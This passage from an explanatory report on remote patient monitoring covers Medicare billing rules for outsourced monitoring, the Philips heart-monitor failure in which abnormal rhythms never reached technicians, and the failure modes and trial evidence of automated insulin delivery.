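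- Staff time, 24 minutes: $52
- Total: $126

Once she has met her yearly deductible, Medicare normally pays 80% of this, about $100, and she or her supplementary insurer owes the other $25. If her doctor spends another five minutes deciding on the extra diuretic, the total rises to 29 minutes, but the payment stays the same because it doesn't increase until 40 minutes.

In the second month she visits her sister, sends readings on nine days and needs only 12 minutes of the nurse's time. The practice can bill $78 ($52 plus $26) for that month, but in 2025 it could have billed nothing.

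The device fee covers the scale, the connection and the software that raises alerts. The timed codes cover reviewing the data, talking to the patient and deciding what to do. Nobody pays the patient for taking the measurements, or her daughter for helping. More importantly, Medicare has no code for keeping staff available. A nurse who sits at the dashboard through a night with no alerts earns the practice nothing, because only minutes spent on a particular patient count.

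Whether a service can afford night cover therefore depends on how many patients it has. At a hypothetical $50 an hour, a nurse on duty for 12 hours every night costs $18,000 a month. For a service with 500 patients, that is $36 per patient, more than a third of the $104 it can bill for each patient in an ordinary month with 20 minutes of staff time. For a company with 5,000 patients, it is $3.60 per patient, provided that one nurse can handle all their night-time alerts.

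Medicare also pays poorly for following up with patients who stop responding. If the woman stops weighing herself and does not answer the phone, a nurse may spend half an hour trying to reach her and have nothing to bill, because they never spoke.

### General supervision

Medicare lets a doctor bill for work that other people do as part of the doctor's own service, which is called "incident to" billing. For most such services, the doctor has to be immediately available. Remote monitoring needs only general supervision, so the doctor directs and controls the work overall but does not have to be present. Since 2020, CMS has allowed the staff who do this work to be leased or contracted, as McDermott+ explains. A practice in Georgia can therefore bill for monitoring done by a company's nurse in another state.

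Dianne Williams, a patient in rural Georgia, has roughly this kind of care. Her blood pressure cuff sends data to her local doctor and to a remote nurse, who phones once a month, and she sees the doctor every quarter. She said that she had lost weight and lowered her blood pressure, and that she liked having somebody tell her how she was doing (Zionts, 2026, *Many Medicare Patients Could Lose Access to Remote Monitoring Devices*).

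If a vendor is involved, the woman whose weight rose by 2.1 kg would probably deal with the vendor's nurse first. The vendor's software receives the reading and raises an alert, and the nurse opens it and phones her. Unless the practice has given the nurse a protocol for diuretics, she cannot change the dose and has to message the practice. The doctor reads the message between appointments and decides what to do. Somebody then has to tell the patient, and the vendor's notes have to be added to the practice's records.

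Unlike Germany's rules, Medicare's payment conditions set no deadline for any of these steps. A practice and its vendor can agree on any response times, or none. The doctor who bills is still answerable to Medicare for the service, but may know little about the vendor's weekend staffing.

McDermott+ give several reasons why practices accept this. Few can afford to build the technology, their nurses have other patients to see, and a vendor can spread the cost of a monitoring centre over many clients. Outsourcing also shifts some of the responsibility for training, equipment and quality checks, "though not necessarily all legal risk".

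A practice with 500 patients who each receive 20 minutes of staff time a month can bill about $52,000 a month for some 167 hours of work, roughly what one full-time nurse works. Equipment, software and the vendor's fee come out of that, but the practice and the vendor still have a good reason to enrol more patients. If the contract pays the vendor for each patient billed, the vendor earns the same whether its nurse catches a deterioration or talks for 20 minutes with a stable patient.

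### What the inspector general found

The Office of Inspector General (OIG) audits the Department of Health and Human Services, which includes CMS. In *Additional Oversight of Remote Patient Monitoring in Medicare Is Needed* (2024), it reported that more than ten times as many Medicare patients received remote monitoring in 2022 as in 2019, and that payments had passed $300 million a year. About 43% of the patients were missing at least one of the three components: set-up and education, the device, and treatment management, which the timed codes pay for.

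The 43% figure comes from claims, which can miss care that patients received. In 2022 a nurse could not bill for spending 15 minutes on a patient, so the patient appears in the data as having received no treatment management that month. Some patients may already have owned a suitable device. McDermott+, whose readers include monitoring companies, argues that many of the concerns are inherent in a system with a separate code for each component. These factors explain some of the 43%, but nobody knows how much. Claims can also overstate care, because a claim for a device shows that readings arrived but not that anyone looked at them.

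Medicare could not settle the question from its own data. Claims did not show who had ordered the monitoring, what kind of reading the patient was sending or which device they used. Under "incident to" billing, a claim also names the supervising doctor, regardless of who did the work. If the woman's Saturday alert went unread, Medicare's records would not show whether a nurse at the practice or a vendor in another state should have read it.

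The second report, *Billing for Remote Patient Monitoring in Medicare* (2025), put payments for 2024 at more than $500 million, 31% above the year before. It described billing patterns that could point to fraud or waste:

- a practice adds a very large number of patients in a single month
- a practice bills for patients it had no earlier relationship with
- patients receive a device, but nobody bills for managing their treatment
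- two practices bill for the same patient
- a practice bills for several devices for one patient

Auditors can use these patterns to decide where to look, but some will have innocent explanations. A sudden rise in patients may mean only that a practice has just signed a contract with a vendor. Monitoring large numbers of people whom the practice had never seen is harder to defend. OIG had also found companies "cold calling" older people to sign them up for monitoring they did not need. A patient recruited this way can be billed every month for blood pressure readings that no doctor knows about.

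### The proposal of July 2026

CMS responded on 14 July 2026 with its proposed fee schedule for 2027. From January, it would pay for remote monitoring only if clinical staff employed by the practice did the work. Holland & Hart's *Proposed CMS CY 2027 Physician Fee Schedule Rule Tightens RPM Requirements* quotes CMS's argument that outsourcing "can fragment care". CMS also argued that the billing doctor may be too little involved. Contracted staff often have no relationship with the patient, the doctor or the rest of the care team, and speak to the patient only by phone or online.

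The proposal left vendors a smaller role. Practices could still buy software and technical services from them, and a nurse employed by the practice could work from anywhere under general supervision. But many vendors sell devices, software and nursing services as a package, so they would have had to restructure their businesses in under six months.

CMS also wanted each patient to have an initiating visit when monitoring begins. The billing practitioner would have to see the patient in person or by video, discuss the monitoring, judge whether it was suitable and obtain consent. A visit for another purpose would not count if nobody mentioned monitoring. CMS would also limit therapeutic monitoring to established patients, as it already did for physiologic monitoring.

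CMS also proposed to pay less. It suspected that devices had become cheaper than it originally estimated, and it lacked reliable invoices to check. For the timed codes, it proposed to remove practice expenses from the calculation, reasoning that the cost lies in the work of the doctor or another qualified professional, not in clinical staff time. This is hard to reconcile with the employment rule in the same proposal, which would require practices to hire their own monitoring staff even though the fee would no longer include the cost of those staff.

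### The objections

Most of the public objections concerned rural patients. Caroline Pearson, director of the Peterson Center on Healthcare, a nonprofit that works on affordability, told Zionts that the rule would "virtually eliminate" or sharply reduce remote monitoring for many Medicare patients, with rural communities among the hardest hit. Critics quoted in *New Medicare rule threatens telemedicine access for rural seniors* (Etzel, 2026) warned of the same danger to rural seniors. The community pharmacists' association argued that some pharmacists would no longer be able to provide monitoring (NCPA, 2026).

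The states also had a stake in whether Medicare kept paying for contracted staff. Landi (2026) reported in *States are betting millions on remote monitoring* that they were putting billions of dollars into remote monitoring and virtual care to make up for the shortage of rural services. If the payments stopped, many of the providers who were supposed to use that equipment would lose the income that keeps such programmes running.

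A simple calculation supports the rural objection. A small practice with 60 monitored patients, at 20 minutes each, has 20 hours of monitoring work a month. It can bill about $6,200 a month for those patients, which looks like enough to pay somebody for 20 hours, but the work comes in small pieces every day, and the practice also needs cover for weekends, holidays and illness. It could spread the work among its existing nurses, but rural practices often have none to spare. Several practices could share a nurse, but each would have to employ her.

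The forecasts of collapse come from vendors and their clients, who had money at stake, or from people who share their view of the rule. CMS did not know how common third-party staffing was. It asked the public about this and about how the ban would affect access, which suggests that it had chosen the ban before measuring the practice it wanted to end.

### What the final rule adopted

CMS released the final rule on 4 November 2026. Littrell (2026), in *Medicare's final 2027 fee schedule cuts pay*, sets out the remote monitoring provisions:

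| Requirement | Proposed in July | Adopted in November |
|---|---|---|
| Only staff employed by the practice | From 2027 | From 1 January 2029 |
| A separately reportable initiating visit | From 2027 | From 2027 |
| Therapeutic monitoring for established patients only | From 2027 | From 2027 |
| New values for the services | From 2027 | From 2027 |

The ban on contractors has been delayed by two years, but it will still take effect unless CMS changes it or Congress intervenes. NCPA announced the delay as a victory. *CMS postpones RPM payment halt for 2 years* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that lobbyists for virtual care companies want to use the two years to work with CMS on keeping the payments while reducing fraud. Bills before Congress, including the Rural Patient Monitoring Access Act, would expand remote monitoring in rural areas.

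The initiating visit requirement may change more in 2027 than the ban does in 2029. A company that finds patients by cold calling now needs a doctor to see each of them first, at a visit that generates its own claim. This is a small burden for the woman with heart failure, since she sees her doctor anyway. The visit is also a good time to tell her who reads her weight, at what hours, and whom to call when nobody is reading it, though Medicare does not require the doctor to cover those points.

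Practices will also earn less per patient. The conversion factor falls from $33.40 to $32.63, which lowers the payment for an ordinary month of the device and 20 minutes of treatment management from about $104 to $101.50. That figure does not include the effect of the new values for the services. The codes are due for another survey in January 2028, so a practice deciding whether to hire a monitoring nurse for 2029 does not yet know what Medicare will pay for the nurse's work.

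### Is employment a good proxy for accountability?

Employing the nurse does give a practice some control. It can set her hours, give her full access to the patient's record, correct her mistakes and put her in the same meetings as the doctor. If a vendor's nurse regularly misses alerts, the practice may never learn her name, and all it can do is complain to the company or end the contract. A contractor can also fail many patients at once, as happened with Philips's heart monitors.

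But a nurse employed by the practice can fail in the same ways. She can work from home in another state, follow 2,000 patients and leave at five on Friday, and the practice will still meet the rule. A practice could also hire a vendor's nurse directly for the hours she spends on its patients, and she would work at the same desk with the same software and know no more about the woman's ankles than before. The Quebec nurse who was overwhelmed by alerts was covering for colleagues, not working for an outside company.

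Employing the monitoring staff directly also does little to prevent the patterns in OIG's 2025 report. The initiating visit addresses the problem of patients the practice had never seen, and CMS can find duplicate claims and extra devices by checking its own data. A practice that hands out blood pressure cuffs but never manages anyone's treatment can do so with employed staff.

The best trial evidence suggests that who employs the monitoring staff is not the deciding factor. In the German trial TIM-HF2, the treating doctors did not employ the monitoring centre's staff, and Germany's insured service also allows the doctors and the centre to be separate businesses. From 2029, an American practice that hired such a centre as a contractor could not bill Medicare for the centre's work, however promptly the centre responded. To qualify, the centre would have to become the billing practice, with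 its own doctors and initiating visits.

CMS could require accountability more directly. OIG recommended in 2024 that claims name whoever ordered the monitoring. CMS could also require claims to name the organisation that reviews the data, and require a written response time and a record of when somebody opened each alert. An auditor could then compare vendors with employed teams, which nobody can do from Medicare's claims today.

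CMS has invited comments on replacing the 17 codes with four, but has not proposed the change. A single monthly fee would cover the device, a minimum number of days of readings and at least 20 minutes of treatment management, including a live conversation. A practice could no longer collect the device fee without managing the patient's treatment. However, it would get nothing for a stable patient who needed only 12 minutes, which is the problem that CMS solved in 2026, and a nurse would have a reason to extend those 12 minutes to 20.

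### Paying for results, or for fewer diseases

CMS is also trying a payment that does not depend on minutes. In December 2025 it announced ACCESS (Advancing Chronic Care with Effective, Scalable Solutions), a voluntary ten-year model with a first start date in July 2026. Organisations in the model use technology to treat people with conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes, chronic pain or depression. The payment per patient is fixed, and organisations receive all of it only if enough of their patients reach a target, such as a set fall in blood pressure.

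For early heart and metabolic conditions, including high blood pressure, CMS set the ACCESS payment at about $360 for a patient's first year. A practice that bills for the device and 20 minutes of staff time every month collects nearly $1,250 over the same period. An organisation in ACCESS therefore has to rely much more on software, and is free to do so because it does not have to log a nurse's time to be paid.

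A technology company can join ACCESS by enrolling in Medicare itself and naming a physician responsible for clinical oversight, so it answers to Medicare directly rather than through another practice. The patient's own doctor receives updates and can bill a small fee for reviewing them. It is clearer who provides the service under this arrangement than under "incident to" billing.

Medicare's payment rules are less clear about individual failures. If 300 of 500 patients lower their blood pressure, the organisation may earn its full payment even if it ignored a reading that year that should have sent a patient to hospital. The organisation also gains from enrolling people who are likely to improve. Patients' results are measured over a year, so the first full set cannot arrive before the summer of 2027.

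UnitedHealthcare, the largest private health insurer in the United States, announced that from January 2026 it would cover remote physiologic monitoring only for heart failure and for high blood pressure in pregnancy, because it considered the evidence for other uses insufficient. The change was to include its Medicare plans. After protests from doctors and monitoring companies, UnitedHealthcare postponed the change shortly before it was due to start.

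Coverage under the policy would not have depended on who employed the nurse or whether the patient got better. The 78-year-old woman would have kept her scale, even with an unsupervised vendor. A patient like Dianne Williams, whose blood pressure had come down with the help of a nurse she liked, would have lost her coverage.

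## The Philips heart monitor failure: heart events that no technician saw

A doctor who uses an outside monitoring service relies on it to notice its own mistakes. Between July 2022 and July 2024, a service owned by Philips failed to show its technicians some of the abnormal heart rhythms that patients' monitors had sent, including some serious enough that a technician should have notified the doctor. FDA's *Outpatient Telemetry Correction*, a notice from the US medical device regulator, lists 109 reported injuries and two reported deaths related to the failure.

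### How the service should work

Doctors order mobile cardiac outpatient telemetry (MCOT) when a patient has fainted or had palpitations and a short ECG in the clinic may miss the cause. The patient wears a sensor patch for up to 30 days and replaces it about every five days. Philips states in a brochure for doctors, *MCOT (Mobile Cardiac Outpatient Telemetry)* (2022), that 26% of the events the service detects occur after the first two weeks.

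Innolitics' *Braemar Telemetry Patch System*, a copy of the device's FDA clearance file, describes how the data travels. The patch sends the heart trace to a handheld monitor, where an algorithm looks for abnormal rhythms. The monitor sends the data over the mobile network to a monitoring centre. Technicians there look at the trace and decide whether they agree with the algorithm. They notify the doctor of urgent events using criteria the doctor can adjust, according to Philips' *Get insights powered by our SmartDetect algorithm*. The doctor also receives daily reports and a final report.

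These notifications often change the patient's care. Philips reported in 2024 that, in a University of Arizona study, more than 85% of patients with an "emergent" (emergency) notification had unscheduled follow-up care and more than 25% had a procedure.

The service is not for patients with potentially life-threatening rhythms who need monitoring in hospital. But doctors order it for patients who have fainted for no known reason, because nobody yet knows how dangerous their heart rhythm is.

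Philips acquired the service in February 2021, when it completed its $2.8 billion purchase of the heart-monitoring company BioTelemetry, according to Cardiovascular Business' *FDA announces recall after Philips heart monitor software failed to send alerts*. Philips' subsidiary Braemar makes the patch system and the software that the technicians use, so the manufacturer and the monitoring service belong to the same company, which matters for liability.

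### The step that was off

The technicians' software, the Monitoring Service Application, includes a step named "Secondary Analysis". According to FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Monitoring Service Application (MSA)* (2024), this step was off, and as a result "a percentage" of the incoming events never reached a technician. The record does not give the percentage or explain what the step normally does. The events that should have gone to doctors included:

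- atrial fibrillation, which raises the risk of stroke
- pauses, when the heart stops beating for a few seconds
- supraventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that starts above the main pumping chambers
- ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm in the main pumping chambers that can be fatal
- second- or third-degree heart block, when some or all of the electrical signals from the upper chambers fail to reach the lower ones

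The FDA recorded the cause as "use error". The user was almost certainly the monitoring service rather than a doctor or patient, because the same record lists only one copy of the software in use. Philips describes the fault as a "software configuration issue", which is consistent with that, because the program could do the analysis but was not set to do it. Neither account includes who chose the setting, or why. The record covers software versions 6.5 to 7.4, so the fault probably survived at least one major update. The FDA can revise the recorded cause until the recall closes.

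The scale is also uncertain. The record lists a quantity of about 130,000 and 41,282 customers. Fierce Biotech's *FDA elevates Philips cardiac telemetry recall over unflagged ECG alerts* describes the 130,000 as patches, but the figure more likely counts patients or prescriptions. A patient who wears the monitor for 30 days uses about six patches, so 130,000 patches would supply only about 22,000 such patients, fewer than the number of customers.

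The reports of 109 injuries and two deaths relate to the issue but do not prove that a lost event caused the harm. A patient with atrial fibrillation can have a stroke even with prompt treatment. The count could also be too low. A doctor who treated a stroke in 2023 had no reason to connect it to a monitoring report that showed a normal rhythm. The FDA also published its figures less than four weeks after Philips's December 2024 letter, and many practices may not have reviewed their patients by then.

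### Why a missing alert looks like good news

Suppose the 78-year-old woman with heart failure nearly faints at breakfast in March 2023, and her doctor orders a monitor. On the ninth night her heart pauses for six seconds. The monitor detects and transmits the pause, but no technician looks at it. Her final report shows only a few extra beats, so the doctor reassures her. She keeps taking a drug that slows her heart and may have caused the pause.

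The doctor had no reason to suspect a problem, because most patients never have an urgent event and the fault affected only some events, so reports with other findings kept arriving. The woman could not tell either. Philips tells patients that the monitor may alert them to a low battery or a loose wire but never to a heart rhythm, and that the centre will contact them only if their doctor has asked it to. A patient with a healthy heart would have heard just as little. The monitor's checks on itself would not have revealed the fault, because the monitor was working. Billing would not have revealed it either, since the service charges a flat rate however long the patient wears the device.

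A clean report had also become less trustworthy. In a hypothetical group of 100 patients, 20 have a serious rhythm problem and the service normally reports 18 of them. The other 82 patients get a clean report, and two of these, or about 2%, have a problem. If a fault loses half of the 18 reports, 91 patients get a clean report and 11 of them, or about 12%, have a problem. A doctor who didn't know about the fault would still assume a risk of about 2%.

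A single practice could not have spotted the trend either. If the 130,000 are patients, the average customer had about three over two years. With so few patients, a practice could not have learned anything from receiving one urgent notification in the first year and none in the second.

False alarms are easier to discover than missing alerts because they bring the patient to a doctor, though sometimes the discovery comes too late. Law & Crime's *'Insufficient sedation'* describes a lawsuit by an Iowa woman who alleges that a faulty heart monitor from another company, Zoll, led to surgery she did not need. She can ask why she had the operation, but a patient whose alert went missing has no such event to ask about.

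Philips began recalling another software product, CareEvent, in November 2023 because push notifications could fail to reach the user, according to RecallCheck's *(1) CareEvent, Model No. 866435 (2) CareEvent Upgrade, Model no. 866436*.

### Checks that would have shown it

Testing the algorithm would not have revealed the fault. Philips's 2022 brochure advertised "no false negatives" for atrial fibrillation episodes of at least 30 seconds, based on a standard database of heart recordings. Such a test cannot show whether a detected event gets lost at the next step. Germany requires a daily connection test for implants that transmit only when something happens, but that would not have helped here, because the data did arrive. The service needed to check the whole route from the patient to the doctor.

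#### Counting events in and out

The simplest check is to reconcile the events received with the events reviewed. These figures for one day are invented:

| Events | Number |
|---|---|
| Received from patients' monitors | 10,000 |
| Reviewed by a technician | 7,900 |
| Closed by an approved rule, for example as duplicates | 1,500 |
| Still waiting | 100 |
| Unaccounted for | 500 |

The last number should be zero. If it is 500, somebody can start looking for the cause the next morning. The check needs no medical judgement, and it works even when only a small share of events goes missing. It can fail if the software counts lost events as closed by a rule, because the totals then balance. Technicians should therefore open a random sample of closed events every week.

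If each patient's report included the same counts, the doctor could see a gap too. A doctor who saw that the centre had received 41 events and reviewed 29 would at least make a phone call.

#### Sending a test event

The service can also test the system by attaching an old recording of ventricular tachycardia to an invented patient, then checking that a technician opens it and that a notification reaches a test address in time. One test a day might have missed the Philips fault, since many events still got through. The service would need a test for every type of event and device, and it should run them after each software update or change of settings.

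#### Comparing alert rates

A large service can predict how many urgent notifications it will send. If it monitors 5,000 patients a month and 10% of them normally trigger one, it expects 500. The standard deviation, a measure of how much the number varies by chance, is √(5,000 × 0.1 × 0.9), or about 21. A month with 400 would be almost five standard deviations below the expected number, and someone should investigate. A month with 480 would not stand out, so when a fault affects few patients, this check is weaker than counting.

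The service also has to compare each month with a fixed period in which it knows everything worked. If it compares each month only with the one before, a sudden fault shows up as one odd month, and then the lower number looks normal.

Hodson (2026), in *Implicity ILR ECG Analyzer Receives FDA Clearance*, describes software that re-examines alerts from implanted heart monitors and removes up to 76% of the false ones. A clinic that installs such a filter expects fewer alerts, so if the filter also started to remove true alerts, the clinic might mistake the further drop for an improvement.

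#### Reading the whole trace again

According to Philips, the monitor can store up to 30 days of ECG data. Each month, a second technician could read the full recordings of a few patients and compare them with the reports their doctors received. This check is slow and expensive, but it can also find events that the algorithm missed, which the other checks won't do reliably.

### From the fault to the letter

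Neither the FDA's notice nor Philips's public statement gives the date when the company discovered the fault. The affected period ends in July 2024, so the company may have found it then, or an update may have restored the missing step by accident. Philips sent its letter to customers on 18 December 2024, about five months after that period ended. If an event was lost in July 2022, the doctor was not warned until 29 months later.

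Some reports give an earlier date. Fierce Biotech wrote that Philips had alerted health care providers in November, and MedTech Dive found a recall date of 20 November in the FDA's database, which now lists 18 December. Philips may have sent two letters, because the FDA record also mentions an "Updated Communication" with instructions for customers.

The FDA announced the correction on 13 January 2025, according to the American College of Cardiology's *FDA Update*. The agency classified it as a Class I recall, the most serious type, although nobody had to return a device.

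### Who had to do what afterwards

The correction left much of the work to the practices that had ordered the tests. They had to log in to a website, confirm that they had read the letter, go through a list of their affected patients and choose whether Philips should reprocess the recordings of all, some or none of them. For each patient they chose, Philips would post either a report of the changes or a notice that nothing had changed, and email the practice when it was ready. Philips did not contact patients, so it was up to the practices to tell them and change their treatment.

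Involving the practice makes sense because it may know that a patient has since received a pacemaker or died, and because a letter from the manufacturer could frighten people whose reports had not changed.

Medical practices were poorly placed, however, to choose which recordings to reprocess. A doctor would naturally decide by checking the original reports, which had events missing. The 78-year-old woman's good result, for example, would be a reason to leave her out. And because Philips reprocessed recordings on request, a practice that never logged in would receive no new findings.

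Newly found urgent events appeared in the summary report instead of going through the usual urgent channel, and the FDA warned practices in its notice not to expect a separate notification. This was presumably because a heart rhythm episode from 2023 is no longer itself an emergency. But the woman may still have the same condition and be taking the same drug, so her doctor needs to know about the finding this week, and has to log in to the report to see it.

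The doctor who ordered the monitor may also no longer be treating the patient. Philips (2026) encourages emergency departments to enrol patients in MCOT at discharge. An emergency doctor who enrolled a patient in 2023 may never have seen her again, and would first have to find out who is treating her now.

Philips could have reprocessed every affected recording without waiting for a request, phoned practices about the dangerous findings, and written to patients whose practice had not replied within two weeks. This would have cost the company more, but the failure was in its own service. Practices had to acknowledge the letter, but the published instructions included no request to confirm that they had acted on a finding.

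### Philips's account and the regulators

Philips (2025) wrote that it had acted fast on signals from products in use and "proactively identified" the issue, that the correction concerned a limited number of prescriptions, and that the service was working normally again. The company probably did find the fault itself, as nobody outside was well placed to do so. Its claim to have acted fast is harder to accept, because the fault lasted two years and the letter came five months after it ended. The FDA's record lists the recall as open, which means the correction is not complete.

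The same monitoring business had faced earlier allegations about how it sent heart data to technicians. In the Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement*, the government alleged that BioTelemetry and its subsidiary CardioNet had sent patients' ECG data to India when the American technicians had a backlog, and that fewer than 3% of more than 450 technicians there were properly certified. The companies denied the allegations and agreed in 2022 to pay $44.9 million. The settlement covers services up to 30 June 2022, just before events began to go missing, but neither the agreement nor the recall record links the alleged practices to the missing events.

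BioTelemetry also accepted a five-year integrity agreement, under which an outside organisation assesses its Medicare claims every year, according to the Department of Justice's *Cardiac Monitoring Companies to Pay More than $44.8 Million*. The agreement was therefore in force for much of the time events were going missing. But the outside reviewers had to judge whether the tests were necessary and the bills appropriate, which would not require them to count events that no technician had opened.

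There appears to be no court ruling on the missed events. In its *Warning Letter* (2025), the FDA later criticised how other parts of Philips handled complaints, after inspecting two ultrasound sites in the United States and one site in the Netherlands. At one ultrasound site, 54 investigations had missed their target dates, 23 of them by 100 days. At the Dutch site, staff had traced 11 complaints to software faults but had not passed them to the system for fixing defects. The inspections did not include Braemar, so they cannot explain the heart monitor failure, but they weaken Philips's claim that it acts fast when its products show signs of trouble.

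## Automated insulin delivery: a device that treats and a patient who supervises

In automated insulin delivery, a wrong reading can change the treatment within five minutes, before anyone has seen it, whereas the patient's treatment didn't change when Philips's service lost a heart alert. These systems are for people with diabetes who need insulin, the hormone that lowers blood sugar (glucose). In type 1 diabetes, the body makes little or no insulin. The first systems appeared in 2016, according to *Challenges in and opportunities for individualising diabetes technology* (Bruttomesso, Petrie and colleagues, 2026), a position statement from the European and American diabetes associations. The American association now recommends offering them to all adults who take insulin, whether for type 1 or type 2 diabetes, ADA Meeting News reports.

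### How the loop works

A sensor on the skin measures glucose in the fluid just beneath it. An algorithm in the pump or on a phone predicts the glucose level, usually 30 to 60 minutes ahead, and adjusts the insulin that the pump delivers through a small tube under the skin. Most systems do this about every five minutes (Galeano, Catena Mobilia and colleagues, 2026, *Automated insulin delivery in older adults with type 1 diabetes*). The usual aim is to keep glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL (3.9 to 10 mmol/L).

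This example of one step uses invented numbers and a much simplified rule. The sensor reads 160 mg/dL and glucose is rising by 1 mg/dL a minute, so the algorithm predicts 190 in half an hour, which is 80 above the target of 110. One unit of insulin lowers this person's glucose by 40, so the correction takes two units. Earlier doses still have 1.2 units of effect left, so the person needs another 0.8 units. The pump delivers 0.1 units now, and the algorithm repeats the calculation five minutes later. It gives insulin in small steps because insulin can't be removed once it is under the skin.

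Too much insulin causes low glucose (hypoglycaemia), which can lead to confusion, falls and unconsciousness. With too little, the body burns fat instead of glucose and produces acids called ketones. If these build up, they cause ketoacidosis, which can kill.

With nearly all systems, the user still has to enter how much carbohydrate is in each meal, because insulin from a pump acts too slowly to make up for a meal that wasn't entered. One exception is the iLet, which needs only a rough description of the meal. The user also replaces sensors and tubes, responds to alarms, and keeps insulin and a pen or syringe at hand in case the pump fails.

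### Who decides what

The manufacturer designs the algorithm and sets its limits, including when it stops insulin and which glucose targets it accepts. Targets range from 87 to 180 mg/dL across the systems on sale, and some cannot be changed. The diabetes team helps the patient choose a system, sets the target and other adjustable values, and reviews the data periodically. Good settings seem to improve glucose control. Among 8,542 American users of one system, the MiniMed 780G, who were aged 65 and over, glucose was in range 78.4% of the time. The figure was 81.9% for those with the recommended settings, though people who follow recommendations may also differ in other ways.

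The specialist's role is shrinking. The 2026 commentary *Toward fully algorithmic care for type 1 diabetes* argues that doctors should adjust insulin rates by hand less often and concentrate on training, regular reviews and events such as pregnancy, illness or a technical failure.

The patient or their carer responds to alarms day and night. The pump delivers insulin without the user's approval, whereas a chatbot that advises on doses leaves each decision to the user. In Germany, a heart failure patient's readings go to a centre that must review alerts by a deadline. Diabetes clinics can view a patient's glucose data online, but in ordinary care they do so at reviews and don't monitor alarms overnight.

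### One night, two faults

In a hypothetical case, a 71-year-old man with type 1 diabetes goes to bed at 11 p.m. with a true glucose of 150 mg/dL. His faulty sensor shows 65, so the algorithm stops his insulin and his phone sounds a low-glucose alarm. He drinks a glass of juice, as he has learned to do. At 1 a.m. his glucose is 230, but the sensor still shows 65 and the alarm wakes him again, so he eats some biscuits. By 4 a.m. his glucose is 320, he is thirsty and sick, and ketones are building up because he has had almost no insulin for five hours.

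His wife follows his readings on her own phone. She sees the same 65 and tells him to eat more, but she has no other source of information to check it against. A finger-prick test at 11 p.m. would have exposed the fault, and he might also have noticed it when the juice had no effect on the reading. But he is half asleep and has had hundreds of genuine low alarms, so he has little reason to doubt this one.

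If the tube blocks instead, the sensor reads correctly but the insulin does not arrive. His glucose rises, the algorithm increases the dose, and the pump may record insulin that never reached him. The pump can detect a blockage from the pressure in the tube, but this may take hours at night, when doses are small.

| Fault | What the system does | Who can notice | What somebody has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
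| Sensor reads falsely low | Cuts or stops insulin and warns of low glucose | The user, with a finger-prick test | Remove the sensor, take insulin another way, test for ketones |
| Tube blocks | Orders more insulin, which does not arrive | The user, or a relative who follows the readings | Replace the tube, take insulin another way, test for ketones |
| Pump wrongly detects a blockage | Stops insulin and sounds an alarm | Anyone within earshot | Acknowledge the alarm and restart the insulin |

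In all three cases, someone at the bedside has to fix the problem. A nurse monitoring remotely could at most phone and wake him.

Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026), a news version of an FDA notice, reports that Tandem recalled certain Mobi pumps in November 2026 because they gave false blockage alarms and stopped delivering insulin until the user responded. By 28 October, Tandem had reported 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths. Unlike many machines, an insulin pump is not safe once it stops, because it normally holds only fast-acting insulin, which leaves the body with no reserve.

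### What the trials found

There is good evidence that automated insulin delivery helps. In the iDCL trial, 168 people aged 14 to 71 used either an automated system or a pump and sensor without automatic adjustment. Over six months, time in the target glucose range rose from 61% to 71% with the automated system, a gain of nearly two and a half hours a day.

The largest trial in older people, AIDE-T1D, enrolled 82 participants aged 65 to 86. Each spent 12 weeks with an automated system, 12 with a pump that could only suspend insulin when it predicted a low, and 12 with a pump and sensor that did not adjust insulin automatically. Galeano and colleagues report that full automation added 8.9 percentage points to time in range, about two hours a day. It also cut time below 70 mg/dL from 2.57% to 1.58% (from about 37 minutes a day to 23). The pump that could only suspend insulin cut it almost as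 far, to 1.67%. So most of the protection against lows came from suspending insulin, which also causes the harm when the sensor reads falsely low.

Time in range also rose in two smaller trials of people aged 60 and over, from 69.0% to 75.2% in ORACL (30 participants) and from 71.4% to 79.9% in a trial of the CamAPS FX algorithm (37 participants). Three severe lows still occurred during automated delivery in ORACL. A meta-analysis of five trials with 482 older adults found an 84% lower risk of severe lows with automated delivery. Ketoacidosis was about as rare as with ordinary pumps.

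*Reducing the burden of diabetes through better care across the disease continuum* reports that, in a 13-week randomised trial of 319 adults with type 2 diabetes on insulin, automated delivery added 14 percentage points to time in range compared with a glucose sensor alone. *Closed‐Loop Automated Insulin Delivery in Patients With Type 2 Diabetes* (Ali, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten trials with 786 adults and found a gain of 22 percentage points.

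These results apply mainly to people who can operate the device. Most trials excluded people who had moderate or severe cognitive impairment or advanced frailty, or who lived in a care home. In AIDE-T1D, participants with mild cognitive impairment did as well as the others, which is encouraging but covers only the mildest cases.

### How often the automation stops

Automated mode was on more than 95% of the time in AIDE-T1D, 92.6% in a pilot study of 15 older adults, and 94.7% among CamAPS FX users aged 65 and over in everyday life. At 95%, the system is out of automated mode for an average of 72 minutes a day. That could mean 72 minutes every night or a day and a half once a month, which would place very different demands on the user. The averages also don't show how many interruptions woke someone up.

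In the milder kind of fallback, the automation switches off but the pump keeps running, and the user has to watch for high and low glucose levels that the algorithm would have corrected. After a fault in 85 of Tandem's pumps, for example, the instructions in the FDA's recall record were to turn off the automation and let the pump follow its preset programme. In the more serious kind, the pump stops and the user has to inject insulin.

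Manufacturers build in some exits from automated mode for safety. *2026 Technology Updates and American Diabetes Association Standards of Care*, a podcast for diabetes professionals, calls these exits "kick-outs" and warns that too many can make glucose control worse. An update planned for the Omnipod 5 was meant to reduce them. Users can lose protection against low glucose when automation stops. In one trial of a fully automated system in 26 adults with type 2 diabetes on dialysis, the only severe low in the automated period happened while the algorithm was not running, according to *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes*.

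### The sensors that read too low

On 24 November 2025, Abbott warned that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors gave readings below the true glucose level. The fault came from one of several production lines. Abbott (2025) estimated that about 3 million sensors in the United States were affected, and that about half of these had expired or been used before the warning. Abbott knew of 736 severe adverse events worldwide that were possibly linked to the fault, including 57 in the United States. It also knew of seven deaths that were possibly linked to the fault, none of them in the United States.

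According to the announcement, internal testing found the problem. In *Urgent Medical Device Correction* (2025), a letter to users dated the same day, Abbott says it learned of the fault when users reported wrong readings. Both accounts can be true if the reports prompted the tests, in which case patients who doubted a reading and checked it were the first to detect the fault.

The FDA published an early alert on 2 December. By 7 January 2026, reported serious injuries had risen to 860, while reported deaths remained at seven, according to the FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall*. Some of the added reports may concern injuries from before the warning. The FDA put the recall in its most serious class on 4 February.

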